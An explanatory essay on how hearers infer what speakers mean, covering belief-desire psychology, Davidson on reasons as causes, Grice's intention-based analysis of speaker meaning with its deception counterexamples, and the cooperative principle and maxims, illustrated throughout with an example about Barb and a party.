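# Beliefs, desires and conversational implicature: how we interpret what speakers mean

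## Explaining what people say by what they believe and want

A conversational implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which a hearer can work out from what the speaker did say and how conversation normally goes. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) introduced the term. His account of how hearers do this relies on an older and more general habit of explaining and predicting what people do by asking what they believe and want. Philosophers call this habit belief-desire psychology, or folk psychology. For Grice, people talk for reasons, just as they do other things for reasons, so to work out what a speaker meant, a hearer has to think about her reasons for speaking as well as the meanings of her words. Other theorists doubt that hearers need to think about the speaker's mind nearly as much. Chatbots have recently made the question more pressing, because they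 produce fluent replies but people disagree about whether they believe or want anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives this example. Alan asks Barb, "Are you going to Paul's party?" and Barb answers, "I have to work." In an ordinary setting she means that she isn't going, but she hasn't said so, and the sentence "I have to work" doesn't mean that in English. Grice uses *what is said* in a rather strict sense, for the content that an utterance has through the meaning of its words and the reference of its terms. In this sense, Barb said that she has to work and *implicated* that she isn't going to the party.

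The difference matters most when somebody is being deceptive. Suppose Barb has the day off. Then she lied to Alan. Now suppose that she does have to work, until seven, and plans to be at Paul's by eight. What she said is true, and she has misled Alan without lying to him. (Courts typically make witnesses answer questions directly, which closes off this way of deceiving.)

Alan has to infer what Barb implicated from her words, his own question, the assumption that she was responding to it, and everyday knowledge, such as that going to Paul's party isn't work. If he had asked "What are you going to do today?", Barb could have used the same sentence to convey that she was going to work, without implicating anything about a party. If she had added "But I might be able to leave early" to her actual answer, she would not have implicated that she wasn't going to the party. "I have to work" means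 the same thing in each case, but what Barb could sensibly want Alan to conclude from it varies.

### Belief, desire and intention

Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, mental states that have a proposition as their object. For example, Barb believes that she has to work, and Alan hopes that she will come. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Donald Davidson (2001) identifies these states by how the sentences that report them behave. Swapping two names for the same thing normally keeps a true sentence true, but after "believes that" it can make the sentence false. A man may believe that he is choosing the largest apple in the box without believing that he is choosing the best one, even though the largest apple is also the best.

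Belief and desire have opposite *directions of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if Barb believes that her shift starts at six and it starts at seven, her belief needs correcting. If she wants the evening off and the rota has her working, her desire isn't mistaken, and she would like to change the rota to match it. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) has the standard illustration, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical. But if both have "butter" on them and the man comes home with margarine, he bought the wrong thing, while the detective recorded the purchase incorrectly.

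Intention adds commitment to belief and desire. Barb can rationally want both to go to the party and to keep her job, even on a night when she can't have both. Once she *intends* to work, she has settled the matter, so she stops weighing it up and arranges her evening around working. She can't sensibly also intend to be at Paul's during her shift. Michael Bratman made this commitment to a plan central to his theory of intention in the 1980s. Davidson at first thought he could do without any such state. In 1963 he held that "the intention with which James went to church" doesn't refer to a state or event, but only describes James's going more fully. When he later wrote about intending as a topic of its own, he found it the hardest of the uses of "intention" to explain and came to treat it as the basic one.

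### Reasons and causes

In a belief-desire explanation, a person does A because she wants G and believes that doing A will bring about G. People rarely state both the belief and the desire. In Davidson's example, if a sailor eases the jib because he thinks this will stop the mainsail from backing, nobody needs to add that he wants to stop it from backing.

The inference from what a person believes and wants to what she will do is weaker than it looks. Rupert's *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) carefully states the principle that a person who wants something and believes that an act is the most efficient way to get it will attempt the act, and then lists exceptions. She may believe that the act has consequences she hates far more than she likes the goal. She may also think herself incapable of it, get distracted, or have a brain haemorrhage. Nobody knows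 how to complete the list. Davidson compares a law about how fast a body falls in a vacuum with the truism that a man who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one if he has the opportunity "and no other desire overrides". We can check for a vacuum in advance, but we usually learn that no other desire overrode only by seeing the man eat the omelette.

Davidson's 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", gave this pattern of explanation its best-known form. He argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include wants and urges, but also moral views, senses of duty, economic prejudices and passing fancies. Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason* for the action.

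A primary reason explains an action only under a description. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which has four descriptions, and his wanting the light on explains his flipping the switch but not his alerting the prowler. Speech works the same way. When Barb answers Alan, she makes a noise, tells him that she has to work, turns down the party and perhaps lets a colleague at the next table know who has the late shift. If she had no idea that the colleague was listening, then she informed him, but her reasons don't explain her doing so, and it would be strange to count it as part of what she meant.

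The other claim is that the primary reason causes the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons couldn't be causes, so that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's main argument against them starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Barb wants to answer Alan and also wants to impress her manager, who is in earshot. Saying "I have to work" would do both. If she spoke only to answer Alan, something must distinguish the reason she acted on from the reason she merely had, and Davidson could see nothing except causation that would distinguish them.

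Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, held that giving a reason explains an action by redescribing it as part of a familiar pattern of rules and purposes. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that we often redescribe things in terms of their causes, as when we say that an injured man was burned, so redescription doesn't rule out causation. His opponents also objected that causation requires laws, and that no strict law connects reasons with actions. Davidson accepted that there are no such laws but denied that this rules out causation. Suppose that a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law relating events reported on those two pages, and a law relating hurricanes to catastrophes is hardly more promising. Some law does cover the case, but it describes the events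 in other terms.

*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant again, to the point where people often regard it as obvious. But Davidson himself pointed out a problem with it. In one example, Oedipus is hurrying along the road to kill his father when a surly old man blocks his way. Oedipus kills the man so that he can carry on, and the man is his father. His desire to kill his father caused him to do so, yet he did not do it intentionally. The desire and belief must cause the action *in the right way*, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say what the right way is using only the notions of belief, desire and cause. Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's whole answer has caused confusion about what reasons for action are, and she offers a more minimal, formal account of how an agent's own reasons explain what she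 does. It may not matter much for conversation who is right. Alan needs the distinction between a reason that Barb had and the reason for which she spoke, and any acceptable theory of action will have to include it.

### Speaking as a means to an end

Colin McGinn, in *Gricean Belief and Desire*, applies the pattern to speech. A speaker utters a sentence s because she wants her hearer to believe some proposition p and believes that uttering s will achieve this. For example, McGinn wants you to believe that the sky is blue and believes that the English sentence "the sky is blue" will get you to believe it, just as he wants a beer and believes that going to the fridge is the way to get one. On Grice's analysis of meaning, a speaker also intends her hearer to recognise what she is trying to do, whereas McGinn has no such intention towards the fridge. He infers that a speaker must have correspondingly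 complex desires and beliefs.

In McGinn's example, the speaker says the very thing she wants the hearer to believe. Barb doesn't, so more of the explanation depends on her instrumental belief. She wants Alan to believe she isn't going to the party, and she tries to achieve this by saying "I have to work". That makes sense only if she also believes that Alan will take her to be answering his question and will see that her shift clashes with the party. She could have answered more simply with "No", so presumably she wanted something more, such as to give him her excuse. Alan reasons in the opposite direction, from the utterance to a goal that it would be a reasonable means of achieving, given what Barb believes.

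An obvious objection is that competent speakers grasp Barb's meaning at once, without going through any of this reasoning. Grice's reply applies to reasoning in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains it with one of his examples. Jill thinks that Jack broke his crown, but that he is an Englishman and so will be brave. If asked why that follows, she might offer the premise that all the English are brave, or that they are brave when they break their crowns. She would be offering a premise she is now prepared to stand by, not reporting one she had silently used, but Grice thought she had still been reasoning when she drew her conclusion.

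This fits a little awkwardly with Davidson, because premises that people construct only when somebody asks can't have caused them to speak. But Davidson's account doesn't require those premises to be the cause. A driver who has a standing wish to arrive safely notices a turn coming up and raises his arm to signal. He doesn't need to think any of this in words. Similarly, Barb can have a standing wish to be honest with Alan, hear his question, and answer.

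### One action, many explanations

The examples so far have stipulated what Barb wants and believes. A real observer has to work it out, and one action fits many pairs of belief and desire. Suppose Barb picks up an umbrella on her way out. Perhaps she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. Perhaps she believes that the weather will stay fine and wants to return the umbrella to Paul. An observer who knew either what she wants or what she thinks about the weather could narrow down the other, but seeing her take the umbrella isn't enough to settle either. We can't assign beliefs and desires one at a time, because each affects behaviour only in combination with others. Philosophers call this the *holism* of attitude ascription.

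Asking a speaker what she believes doesn't avoid the problem. Davidson considers a purely behavioural definition of believing that there is life on Mars. On this definition, a man believes it if he produces the sound "Yes" when someone produces the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" in his presence. But that shows the belief only if he understands English, makes the sound intentionally, and makes it in response to what the question means. However we revise the definition, it always needs another condition about his mind.

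An observer can make progress by assuming something about how beliefs and desires work together. Davidson describes a method due to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, for extracting both from choices between gambles. Offer Barb two options. Under option 1 she gets $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't. Under option 2 she gets the kick if it rains and the $1,000 if it doesn't. Let *a* be the value to her of the money, *b* the value of the kick, and *p* her degree of belief that it will rain. If she chooses by expected value, option 1 is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* to her and option 2 is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*. Suppose that she doesn't care which she gets. Then the two are equal, which gives

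(2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*) = 0,

and since she surely prefers the money to the kick, *p* must be ½. We have found one of her degrees of belief without knowing how much she minds being kicked.

If she is indifferent between some third thing and an even gamble on the money and the kick, its value to her is halfway between *a* and *b*. Repeating this step gives us a scale of her values, which we can use to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between getting a prize worth *d* to her for certain and getting the money if Paul's party goes ahead but the kick if it doesn't, her degree of belief that it will go ahead is (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

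All of this assumes that she chooses consistently and that her beliefs and values don't change while we measure them. Davidson spent several years testing versions of the theory on people. In one experiment, with Merrill Carlsmith, subjects made every pairwise choice within a small set of alternatives in each of a series of sessions. At first some of them chose in circles, taking *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. These cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent, although nobody had received any reward or feedback. So the act of choosing alters later choices, which is a problem for a theory that treats preferences as fixed. More surprisingly, when the experimenters pooled each subject's choices over all the sessions, including the early ones, and counted the more frequent choice in each pair as the real preference, almost no inconsistency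 remained.

Davidson reports this in a paragraph and doesn't say how many subjects there were, so it is better used as an illustration than as a finding to rely on. He concluded that when someone behaves inconsistently, interpreters readily attribute some of the behaviour to slips of perception or execution and find a coherent person underneath. He thought we have no choice, because if we found no coherence at all, we would have no grounds for crediting the person with preferences.

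Interpreting speech adds a third unknown, meaning, to belief and desire. Which sentences a speaker holds true depends both on what she believes and on what she means by them, so an interpreter of an unfamiliar language has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and correct, necessarily by the interpreter's own standards, and to allow for error and disagreement once he has begun to understand her. Alan's task is easier because he and Barb share a language, which fixes what she said, and he assumes that she is trying to answer him. Without that assumption, "I have to work" fits many aims. She might want him to beg her to come, offer to take her shift, or stop talking. The assumption can also be false. In the version where Barb plans to turn up at eight, she is relying on Alan to make it.

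### Grice on what belief and desire are for

If we can never establish beliefs and desires one at a time, why believe in them? Grice addressed this question in "Method in Philosophical Psychology", a paper from the mid-1970s. In a passage quoted by bnnyng in *Philosophical psychology should define psychological concepts by their roles in psychological laws*, he treats psychological concepts such as belief and desire as theoretical concepts. They belong to a theory "whose function is to provide, in a systematic way, explanations of behaviour", and these explanations must differ from any that physiology offers or may one day offer. On this approach, we define belief by stating which "laws or quasi-laws" it figures in and how those laws are connected. Holism is then not an objection to these concepts, since we would expect concepts that get their content from a shared theory to depend on one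 another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives familiar examples of these laws. Other things being equal, someone who desires p and believes that if q then p will desire q, and someone who acts on one of two competing desires will act on the stronger. The encyclopedia also gives a different kind of principle, a standard for thinking well: someone who believes p, believes that p entails q, and believes that q is false should give up one of those beliefs. People often fall short of this standard.

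Grice believed that this mixture gives everyday psychology a protection that other theories lack. People ascribe attitudes to each other partly to predict behaviour but also for other reasons, such as caring about one another, so they have a motive to keep the concepts even if a rival theory predicts better. He went further and claimed that people can ask whether one way of explaining is better than another only within such a scheme. For example, a scientist who argues from evidence that we should abandon the concept of belief is asking us to change our beliefs. This is a good argument against abandoning the vocabulary altogether, but much weaker evidence that the vocabulary accurately describes how people think. According to the encyclopedia entry, everyday psychology may indeed get some of the facts wrong while still specifying how we *ought* to think and act.

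Grice would admit any entity that helped "with the housework", under the slogan "they work therefore they exist". By this standard, if Barb's desire to answer Alan and her belief that he will draw the right conclusion explain her remark, then she has that desire and that belief. But the slogan doesn't distinguish between two reasons the explanation might work. There might be separate states inside her that cause her to speak, as Davidson's argument seems to require, or treating her as a rational person with those attitudes might merely yield the right predictions.

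## Speaker meaning as a kind of intention

When Alan explains Barb's remark by what she believes and wants, he also finds out what she meant by it. Grice explained this by holding that to mean something by an utterance is to produce it with a particular kind of intention. On his view, a hearer who identifies that intention has also identified what the speaker meant.

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began by separating two uses of the verb "mean". If the spots on a patient's skin mean measles, then the patient has measles, and it would be contradictory to add that he doesn't. Nobody meant anything *by* the spots. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. The conductor meant something by the rings, or at least should have. Grice called the spots' meaning *natural* and the rings' meaning *nonnatural*. Words also have nonnatural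 meaning, as do some gestures that follow no convention, which is one reason he preferred this distinction to the more familiar one between natural and conventional signs.

The philosopher C. L. Stevenson tried to explain nonnatural meaning by cause and effect. Roughly, he held that a sign means something if it tends to produce an attitude in hearers and speakers tend to use it because they have that attitude, with both tendencies resulting from conditioning in the use of the sign for communication. Grice objected that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers infer that they are going, but putting on a tail coat doesn't mean that one is going to a dance. Stevenson could exclude this case by insisting that the conditioning come from use in communication, but then his explanation would be circular. His theory also leaves out what a particular speaker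 means on a particular occasion, which may differ from what her words standardly mean. Grice was inclined to think this notion was more basic, and he set out to define it first.

### The three clauses

Grice's original definition was a single sentence. The speaker intends her utterance to produce some effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". Later, following Peter Strawson, with whom he had written a well-known paper, he unpacked it. A speaker means something by an utterance if and only if, for some hearer, she produces it intending

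1. that the hearer respond in a certain way,
2. that the hearer recognise that she intends this response, and
3. that this recognition be at least part of the hearer's reason for responding.

An utterance here can be a gesture or a drawing as well as a sentence. When a speaker tells somebody something, the response she intends is a belief, and she means whatever she intends him to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at you one night. You wonder why, and conclude that she intends you to believe that your own lights are off. She probably wouldn't intend that unless they were off, so you believe it.

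Intending to produce a belief isn't enough for speaker meaning. In one of Grice's cases, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends the detective to form a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by leaving the handkerchief, and his plan will fail if the detective realises what he is doing. This is why Grice also requires the speaker to intend the hearer to recognise her intention.

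Someone can be open about wanting another person to believe something and still not *tell* her. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt to recognise that intention, but she can see that John is dead whatever Herod intends her to think. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. Grice thought that neither Herod nor the child means anything in the nonnatural sense.

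Grice compares a photograph with a drawing. Suppose he shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would become suspicious even if he had found the photograph in his room. If Grice draws the scene instead, the drawing gives Mr X no reason to suspect anybody unless he takes Grice to be informing him of something rather than doodling. Grice holds that he means something by the drawing but not by the photograph, because Mr X's belief depends on recognising the intention behind it only in the case of the drawing.

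The clause about reasons also applies to getting people to act. If Grice gets a greedy visitor to leave by throwing a pound note out of the window, he means nothing by it, because he relies on the visitor's greed rather than on the visitor recognising what he wants. He would mean something by pointing to the door. Recognising the speaker's intention must also give the hearer a *reason* to respond, not just cause the response. Suppose a man blushes automatically whenever he hears a certain grunt and recognises that the person grunting wants him to blush. Grice denies that the grunt means anything, because the man doesn't blush for a reason.

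This keeps a speaker's further aims out of what she means. Perhaps Barb hopes that once Alan believes she isn't coming to the party, he will offer her place in his car to someone else. If his offering it depends only on his believing her, and not on his recognising her hope, she didn't mean that he should offer it.

### What a speaker has to believe and want

The three clauses show how complex the beliefs and desires that McGinn attributes to speakers have to be. For Barb to mean that she isn't going to the party, she needs

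- a desire that Alan believe she isn't going,
- a desire that he recognise that she intends him to believe this,
- a desire that he believe it partly because he recognises her intention, and
- a belief that saying "I have to work" may achieve all of this.

That belief depends on more than her expectation that Alan will see the clash with her shift. She must also believe that he can hear her and understands English, and that he thinks she is honest and knows her own plans. If he didn't think this, her intending him to believe something would give him no reason to believe it.

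Barb wants Alan to recognise that she intends him to believe something, which is a belief inside an intention inside a recognition inside a desire. This seems a lot to require of everyone who can say "I have to work", and psychologists dispute whether young children are capable of it. Grice anticipated the worry and denied that he was filling our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Speakers seldom formulate a plan in advance. We attribute intentions to them as we do to people who aren't speaking, by assuming that they intend the normal results of what they do and by looking at the context. We assume that a man who calls for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump, and that someone who puts a cigarette in his mouth and then reaches into his pocket is looking for a light. So Barb doesn't have to run through the list of intentions in her head before she speaks,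 just as a driver doesn't have to think in words before signalling a turn.

### Why wanting to be understood isn't enough

Barb can want something that she believes is impossible, but she can't intend it. So if meaning something requires an intention, she can't mean whatever she likes by whatever she says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the example of someone who says "I know where the keys are" to convey that ostriches are flightless birds. Unless the context is very unusual, this speaker can't rationally expect anybody to recognise her intention. Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, concludes that what a speaker means depends solely on her communicative intentions, but that her expectations constrain which of these she can form.

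Suppose Barb answers Alan's question with "The rota came out today." If she thinks Alan knows about the rota and will guess that she is scheduled to work, she can mean by this that she isn't going. If she thinks he has never heard of it, she can still hope for a lucky guess, but she can't mean that she isn't going. Her meaning depends on what she expects, not on what he knows, so if she wrongly thinks he knows about the rota, she still means that she isn't going, and he misses it.

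In 1957 Grice required only that the speaker assume there is "some chance" that the audience's recognition of her intention will help produce the response she wants. Neale rules out cases in which she thinks there is very little hope of this or none. Grice's version seems better. A lost hiker who flashes her torch at a distant plane may think that the pilot almost certainly won't notice. If he does notice, she will have told him that she needs help, and it would be odd to say that her pessimism kept her from meaning it.

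This also explains why the standard meanings of words matter so much to a theory based on intentions. An English speaker who wants to convey that Paris is beautiful in springtime is far more likely to succeed with those words than with a sentence about the well-being of beet farmers. Some critics think Grice got things backwards when he tried to explain what sentences mean by what speakers mean, since hearers normally use the sentence to find out what the speaker meant. Neale replies that Grice was asking what makes it true that a speaker meant something, not how her hearer discovers it. Still, the reply doesn't show that meaning reduces to intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice's 1968 account of sentence meaning relies on semantic notions, such as the notion of a proposition, which patterns in speakers' intentions can't replace.

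### Hidden intentions

Strawson noticed in 1964 that a speaker can satisfy all three clauses while being devious. Neale describes an example of the kind that Strawson and Stephen Schiffer used, retold here with Barb and Alan. Alan is about to buy a house that Barb thinks is infested with rats. She doesn't want to say so outright, so she lets some rats loose in the house. She knows that Alan is secretly watching her, but he doesn't know that she knows this.

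Alan won't treat these rats as evidence of an infestation, because he has just seen Barb bring them. But he will realise that she is trying to make him believe the house has rats, and since he trusts her, he will conclude that it probably does. Barb intends Alan to believe that the house has rats, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it for that reason. Yet she hasn't told him anything. He thinks she is planting evidence behind his back.

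Strawson proposed a fourth clause, that the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise that she intends him to recognise what she is trying to do. Barb has no such intention. But Schiffer argued that adding clauses never solves the problem. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from him, Alice is at the piano and wants Bob to leave the room. She sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice that he hates. She intends him to leave because he sees that she wants him to, but she also intends him to think that she is relying on the noise to drive him out. A fourth clause like Strawson's excludes this case, because Alice is hiding what she expects Bob's reason for leaving to be.

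A few days later Alice sings "Tipperary" in the same voice. This time she has arranged for a friend to text Bob, "revealing" her trick, so Bob knows that she really intends him to leave because she wants him gone. She intends him to know this, so she satisfies the fourth clause. But Bob thinks he has found her out, and she intends him to think so. She still hasn't told him to leave. A fifth clause could exclude this case, but a more devious Alice could satisfy that clause too and hide something else.

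Grice considered stopping somewhere, on the grounds that sufficiently complicated intentions are beyond human beings. But nobody can say exactly where to stop, and the definition of meaning would depend on how clever people happen to be. He preferred to ban hidden intentions, so that the speaker must not intend to deceive the hearer about the intentions that make up her meaning. Neale adopts a version of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, who ask why a definition of meaning should exclude these elaborate deceptions but allow ordinary lies.

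This worry has a fairly good answer. When Barb has the day off and tells Alan that she has to work, she deceives him about her shift, but she is open about what she wants him to believe, and she needs him to recognise it. In the rats case, she hides her attempt to communicate. A more serious worry is Schiffer's claim that the ban may not exclude some of his more intricate examples. Grice also recognised that the ban could look ad hoc.

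Schiffer's own remedy was *mutual knowledge*, which others call common knowledge. Suppose two people sit facing each other across a table with a candle on it. Each knows that the candle is there, knows that the other knows this, knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on indefinitely. Schiffer required the speaker's intention to be mutual knowledge in this way. Barb's intention isn't, because Alan doesn't know that she knows he is watching.

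Grice worried that the "and so on" brings back a regress. Schiffer thought it harmless, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how people can have mutual knowledge without holding infinitely many thoughts. They only need to learn something in a way that also lets them know that everyone has learned it that way, as people do when they look at a candle together. They can then work out as many further levels as they need. A more serious problem is that if the definition requires Barb and Alan to actually *have* mutual knowledge of her intention, then she means nothing when a passing lorry drowns her out, which is hard to believe. It is better to require that she intends to bring about mutual knowledge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does.

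Gilbert Harman suggested a remedy that is closer to Grice's original wording, in which the speaker relies on the hearer's recognition of *this* intention. She has a single intention, part of which is that the hearer recognise that very intention, rather than a stack of intentions, each about the one below. She can't coherently hide it, because she would be intending him both to recognise it and to miss it. The drawback is that nobody can write out its content in full, since every description of the intention has to mention the intention again. In 1957 Grice remarked that this only seems paradoxical, but he didn't say why.

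### Examinations, reminders and empty rooms

The counterexamples about deception suggest that Grice required too little for speaker meaning, but others suggest that he required too much. A student who writes in an exam that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815 means that it was, but she isn't trying to get the examiner to believe it, since he already knows. In the late 1960s, including in "Utterer's Meaning and Intentions" (1969), Grice proposed instead that the speaker intends the hearer to think that the *speaker* believes the claim. This fits the student, but it makes the main purpose of talk seem to be informing people about our minds rather than about the world.

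Reminders are harder to deal with. In an example from Neale, a host has invited a guest for half past seven. His friend doubts that the guest will turn up and has said so. At seven the two are deep in a philosophical conversation, and the friend, seeing that the host has lost track of time, says that the guest will be there in half an hour. She wants to remind him of the visit, not to give him a new belief about the guest or convince him that she believes what she says. Neale therefore weakens the requirement, so that the speaker need only intend the hearer to actively entertain the thought. This also helps with John Searle's point that people sometimes speak up from a sense of duty without caring whether anyone believes them.

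Reminders also cause trouble for the clause about reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Rachel can't remember an acquaintance's name and Roger says "Rose". He knows that the word alone will jog her memory, so he doesn't intend her recognition of his intention to be her reason for believing him. Neale adds the case of someone who says, in a squeaky voice, "I can speak in a squeaky voice." Her voice is enough to prove the point, so if the clause about reasons were right, she wouldn't have meant what she said. Grice also counts a speaker as *saying* something only if she means it, so she wouldn't have said it either.

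Schiffer and Neale both drop the clause. Without it, Herod does mean that John the Baptist is dead, which Neale is happy to accept. This seems a minor drawback, since most people's intuitions about Herod are uncertain. Grice kept the clause, and the encyclopedia suggests this was partly because he valued conversation as an activity in which people freely respond to reasons. Much conversation is like that, but this is weak support for making reasons part of the definition of meaning.

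Dropping the clause doesn't help with someone who writes in a private diary or rehearses a speech in an empty room. Grice and Schiffer could say that she has a future or possible audience in mind. Schiffer also suggested that such cases involve meaning only in an extended sense, which depends on the ordinary one. William Alston was unconvinced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an announcer who, because it is her job, reads out that the next London train departs at 4 pm, and who doesn't care whether any passenger believes it. She has an audience, and she surely communicates when the train leaves. The standing meaning of the words and the role of the announcement seem to explain how she does so, where Grice would have appealed to her intentions.

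A speaker can perform some speech acts without intending to. A poker player who says "check" when he intended to bet has still checked, because the rules make it so. Followers of Grice reply that such cases belong to the study of institutions, not communication, but the other players would surely think he had communicated something.

### Objectives instead of intentions

In 1971 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed replacing the speaker's intentions with her *objectives*. An objective, in the ordinary sense, is whatever someone is trying to achieve, and people can try to achieve things they don't expect to. This suits the hiker with her torch, who would hesitate to say that she intends to tell the pilot anything, though that is clearly her aim. An objective may also involve less commitment and planning than an intention, so the idea appeals to people who wonder whether machines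 can mean things.

The change leaves most of the other problems unsolved. Getting the examiner to believe that Waterloo was fought in 1815 is neither the student's intention nor her objective, and the announcer's objective need not be to inform the passengers. Barb can conceal an objective from Alan as easily as an intention, so a theory based on objectives also needs a way to handle the rat example.

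## How a hearer works out an implicature

Whether Barb has a full-blown intention or only an objective, Alan can't work out what it is from the meaning of her words alone. Grice thought that hearers also rely on a general expectation about how people talk, which he described in lectures at Harvard in 1967. The main text is *Logic and Conversation* (Grice 1975), which he later reprinted in *Studies in the Way of Words* (1989).

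People in a conversation don't normally exchange disconnected remarks. They have some purpose in common, or at least accept a direction, which they may settle at the start or develop as they go. A casual chat leaves them a lot of room, but at any point some remarks would be out of place. Grice therefore proposed that people expect each other to follow a *cooperative principle*, which tells them to contribute whatever the accepted purpose or direction of the conversation requires at that stage. Under it he put more specific *maxims*, in four groups whose names he took from Kant:

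- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Don't say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly.

Grice had doubts about parts of this list. He thought that giving too much information might only waste time, and that the maxim of relation might already cover any harm it does. He also wondered whether truthfulness belonged with the rest, since the other maxims seem to matter only once a speaker is being truthful. Allott, in *Conversational Implicature*, reports that Grice later put quality above the others because false information isn't information at all. Grice also admitted that he found it exceedingly difficult to say what relevance is and how it shifts during a conversation, which is awkward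 because many of his examples depend on it.

People have similar expectations when they do other things together. If you are helping me to mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I'm mixing ingredients for a cake, I don't expect you to hand me a good book. Grice accepted that people learn these habits in childhood, but he also wanted to show that they are reasonable. For a while he was attracted to the idea that people in a conversation have something like a contract, but this doesn't fit quarrels or letters very well. He came to prefer the argument that anyone who cares about exchanging information or influencing others has an interest in taking part in conversations, and that these are only worth having if people generally follow the maxims. He wasn't certain he could show this.

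### The definition

Speakers sometimes break the maxims. A speaker may do it quietly and so be liable to mislead someone, or she may openly opt out by saying "my lips are sealed". She may also be unable to follow one maxim without breaking another. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip to France, and one of them, who would like to visit a friend, asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the questioner needs, but if the speaker had named a town, he would have been guessing. So he implicates that he doesn't know which town the friend lives in.

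A speaker *flouts* a maxim when she breaks it so openly that she must expect the hearer to notice. Grice's best-known case is a teacher's reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher praises the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials, and writes nothing else. He must be willing to cooperate, since he chose to write at all, and he must know more than this about his own pupil. He therefore seems to want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, namely that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

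Grice's definition covers all these cases. A speaker who says p, or makes as if to say it, conversationally implicates q provided that

1. the hearer is to presume that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle,
2. to square what the speaker says (or his saying it in those words) with this presumption, the hearer must suppose that the speaker thinks q, and
3. the speaker thinks that the hearer can work out or intuitively grasp that he must suppose this, and would expect the hearer to realise that he thinks so.

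"Makes as if to say" is there for irony and similar cases, in which the speaker utters a sentence without meaning what it says.

Condition 2 requires the supposition that the speaker thinks q. Grice's own wording, "the supposition that he is aware that, or thinks that, q is required", is easy to misread as saying that the speaker thinks q is required. Condition 3 makes sense only on the first reading, which Saul (2002) also adopts in *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*. It would be equally wrong to shorten condition 2 to "the speaker believes q", because every speaker believes countless things that she doesn't implicate. The belief counts only if the hearer must ascribe it to her to make sense of her remark.

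Grice also gives a general pattern for the hearer's reasoning, which goes roughly as follows. The speaker has said p. I have no reason to think he isn't following the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle. He couldn't be following them unless he thought q. He knows that I can see this, and knows that I know he knows it. He has done nothing to stop me thinking q. So he intends me to think q, or is at least willing to let me, and he has implicated q.

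The hearer can draw on the meanings and references of the words, the cooperative principle and maxims, the context, and background knowledge, provided he and the speaker both have all this available and know or assume that they do. He can grasp the implicature by intuition, but Grice requires that an argument could replace that intuition. Otherwise the implicature is *conventional* and comes from the meaning of a word. For example, someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" implicates, by using the word "therefore", that the man's bravery follows from his being English.

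According to Allott, theorists largely agree that the argument for a conversational implicature is an inference to the best explanation of why the speaker said those words in those circumstances, so it isn't a proof. Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, separates what gives an utterance an implicature from the mental process by which hearers detect it. Grice's definition is about the former. His pattern shows that a hearer could reach the implicature by reasoning, but it isn't a psychological theory of how hearers actually reach it.

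### Out of petrol

A driver standing beside a car that obviously won't move tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has said only that the garage exists. According to Grice, he has implicated that it is open and has petrol to sell, or at least that it may be open and have petrol. His reply would break the maxim of relation unless he thought this was at least possible.

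Grice gives this explanation in a sentence. Written out in full, it has the driver ascribing quite a few attitudes to the passer-by:

1. Belief: there is a garage round the corner.
2. Belief: the driver has run out of petrol.
3. Belief: the driver wants to get some.
4. Desire: to say something that will help him get it.
5. Belief: mentioning a garage will help only if it may be open and have petrol to sell.
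6. Belief: this garage is, or may be, open and has, or may have, petrol to sell.
7. Belief: the driver can work out that the passer-by believes item 6.
8. Desire: that the driver believe item 6 too (or at least a willingness to let him).

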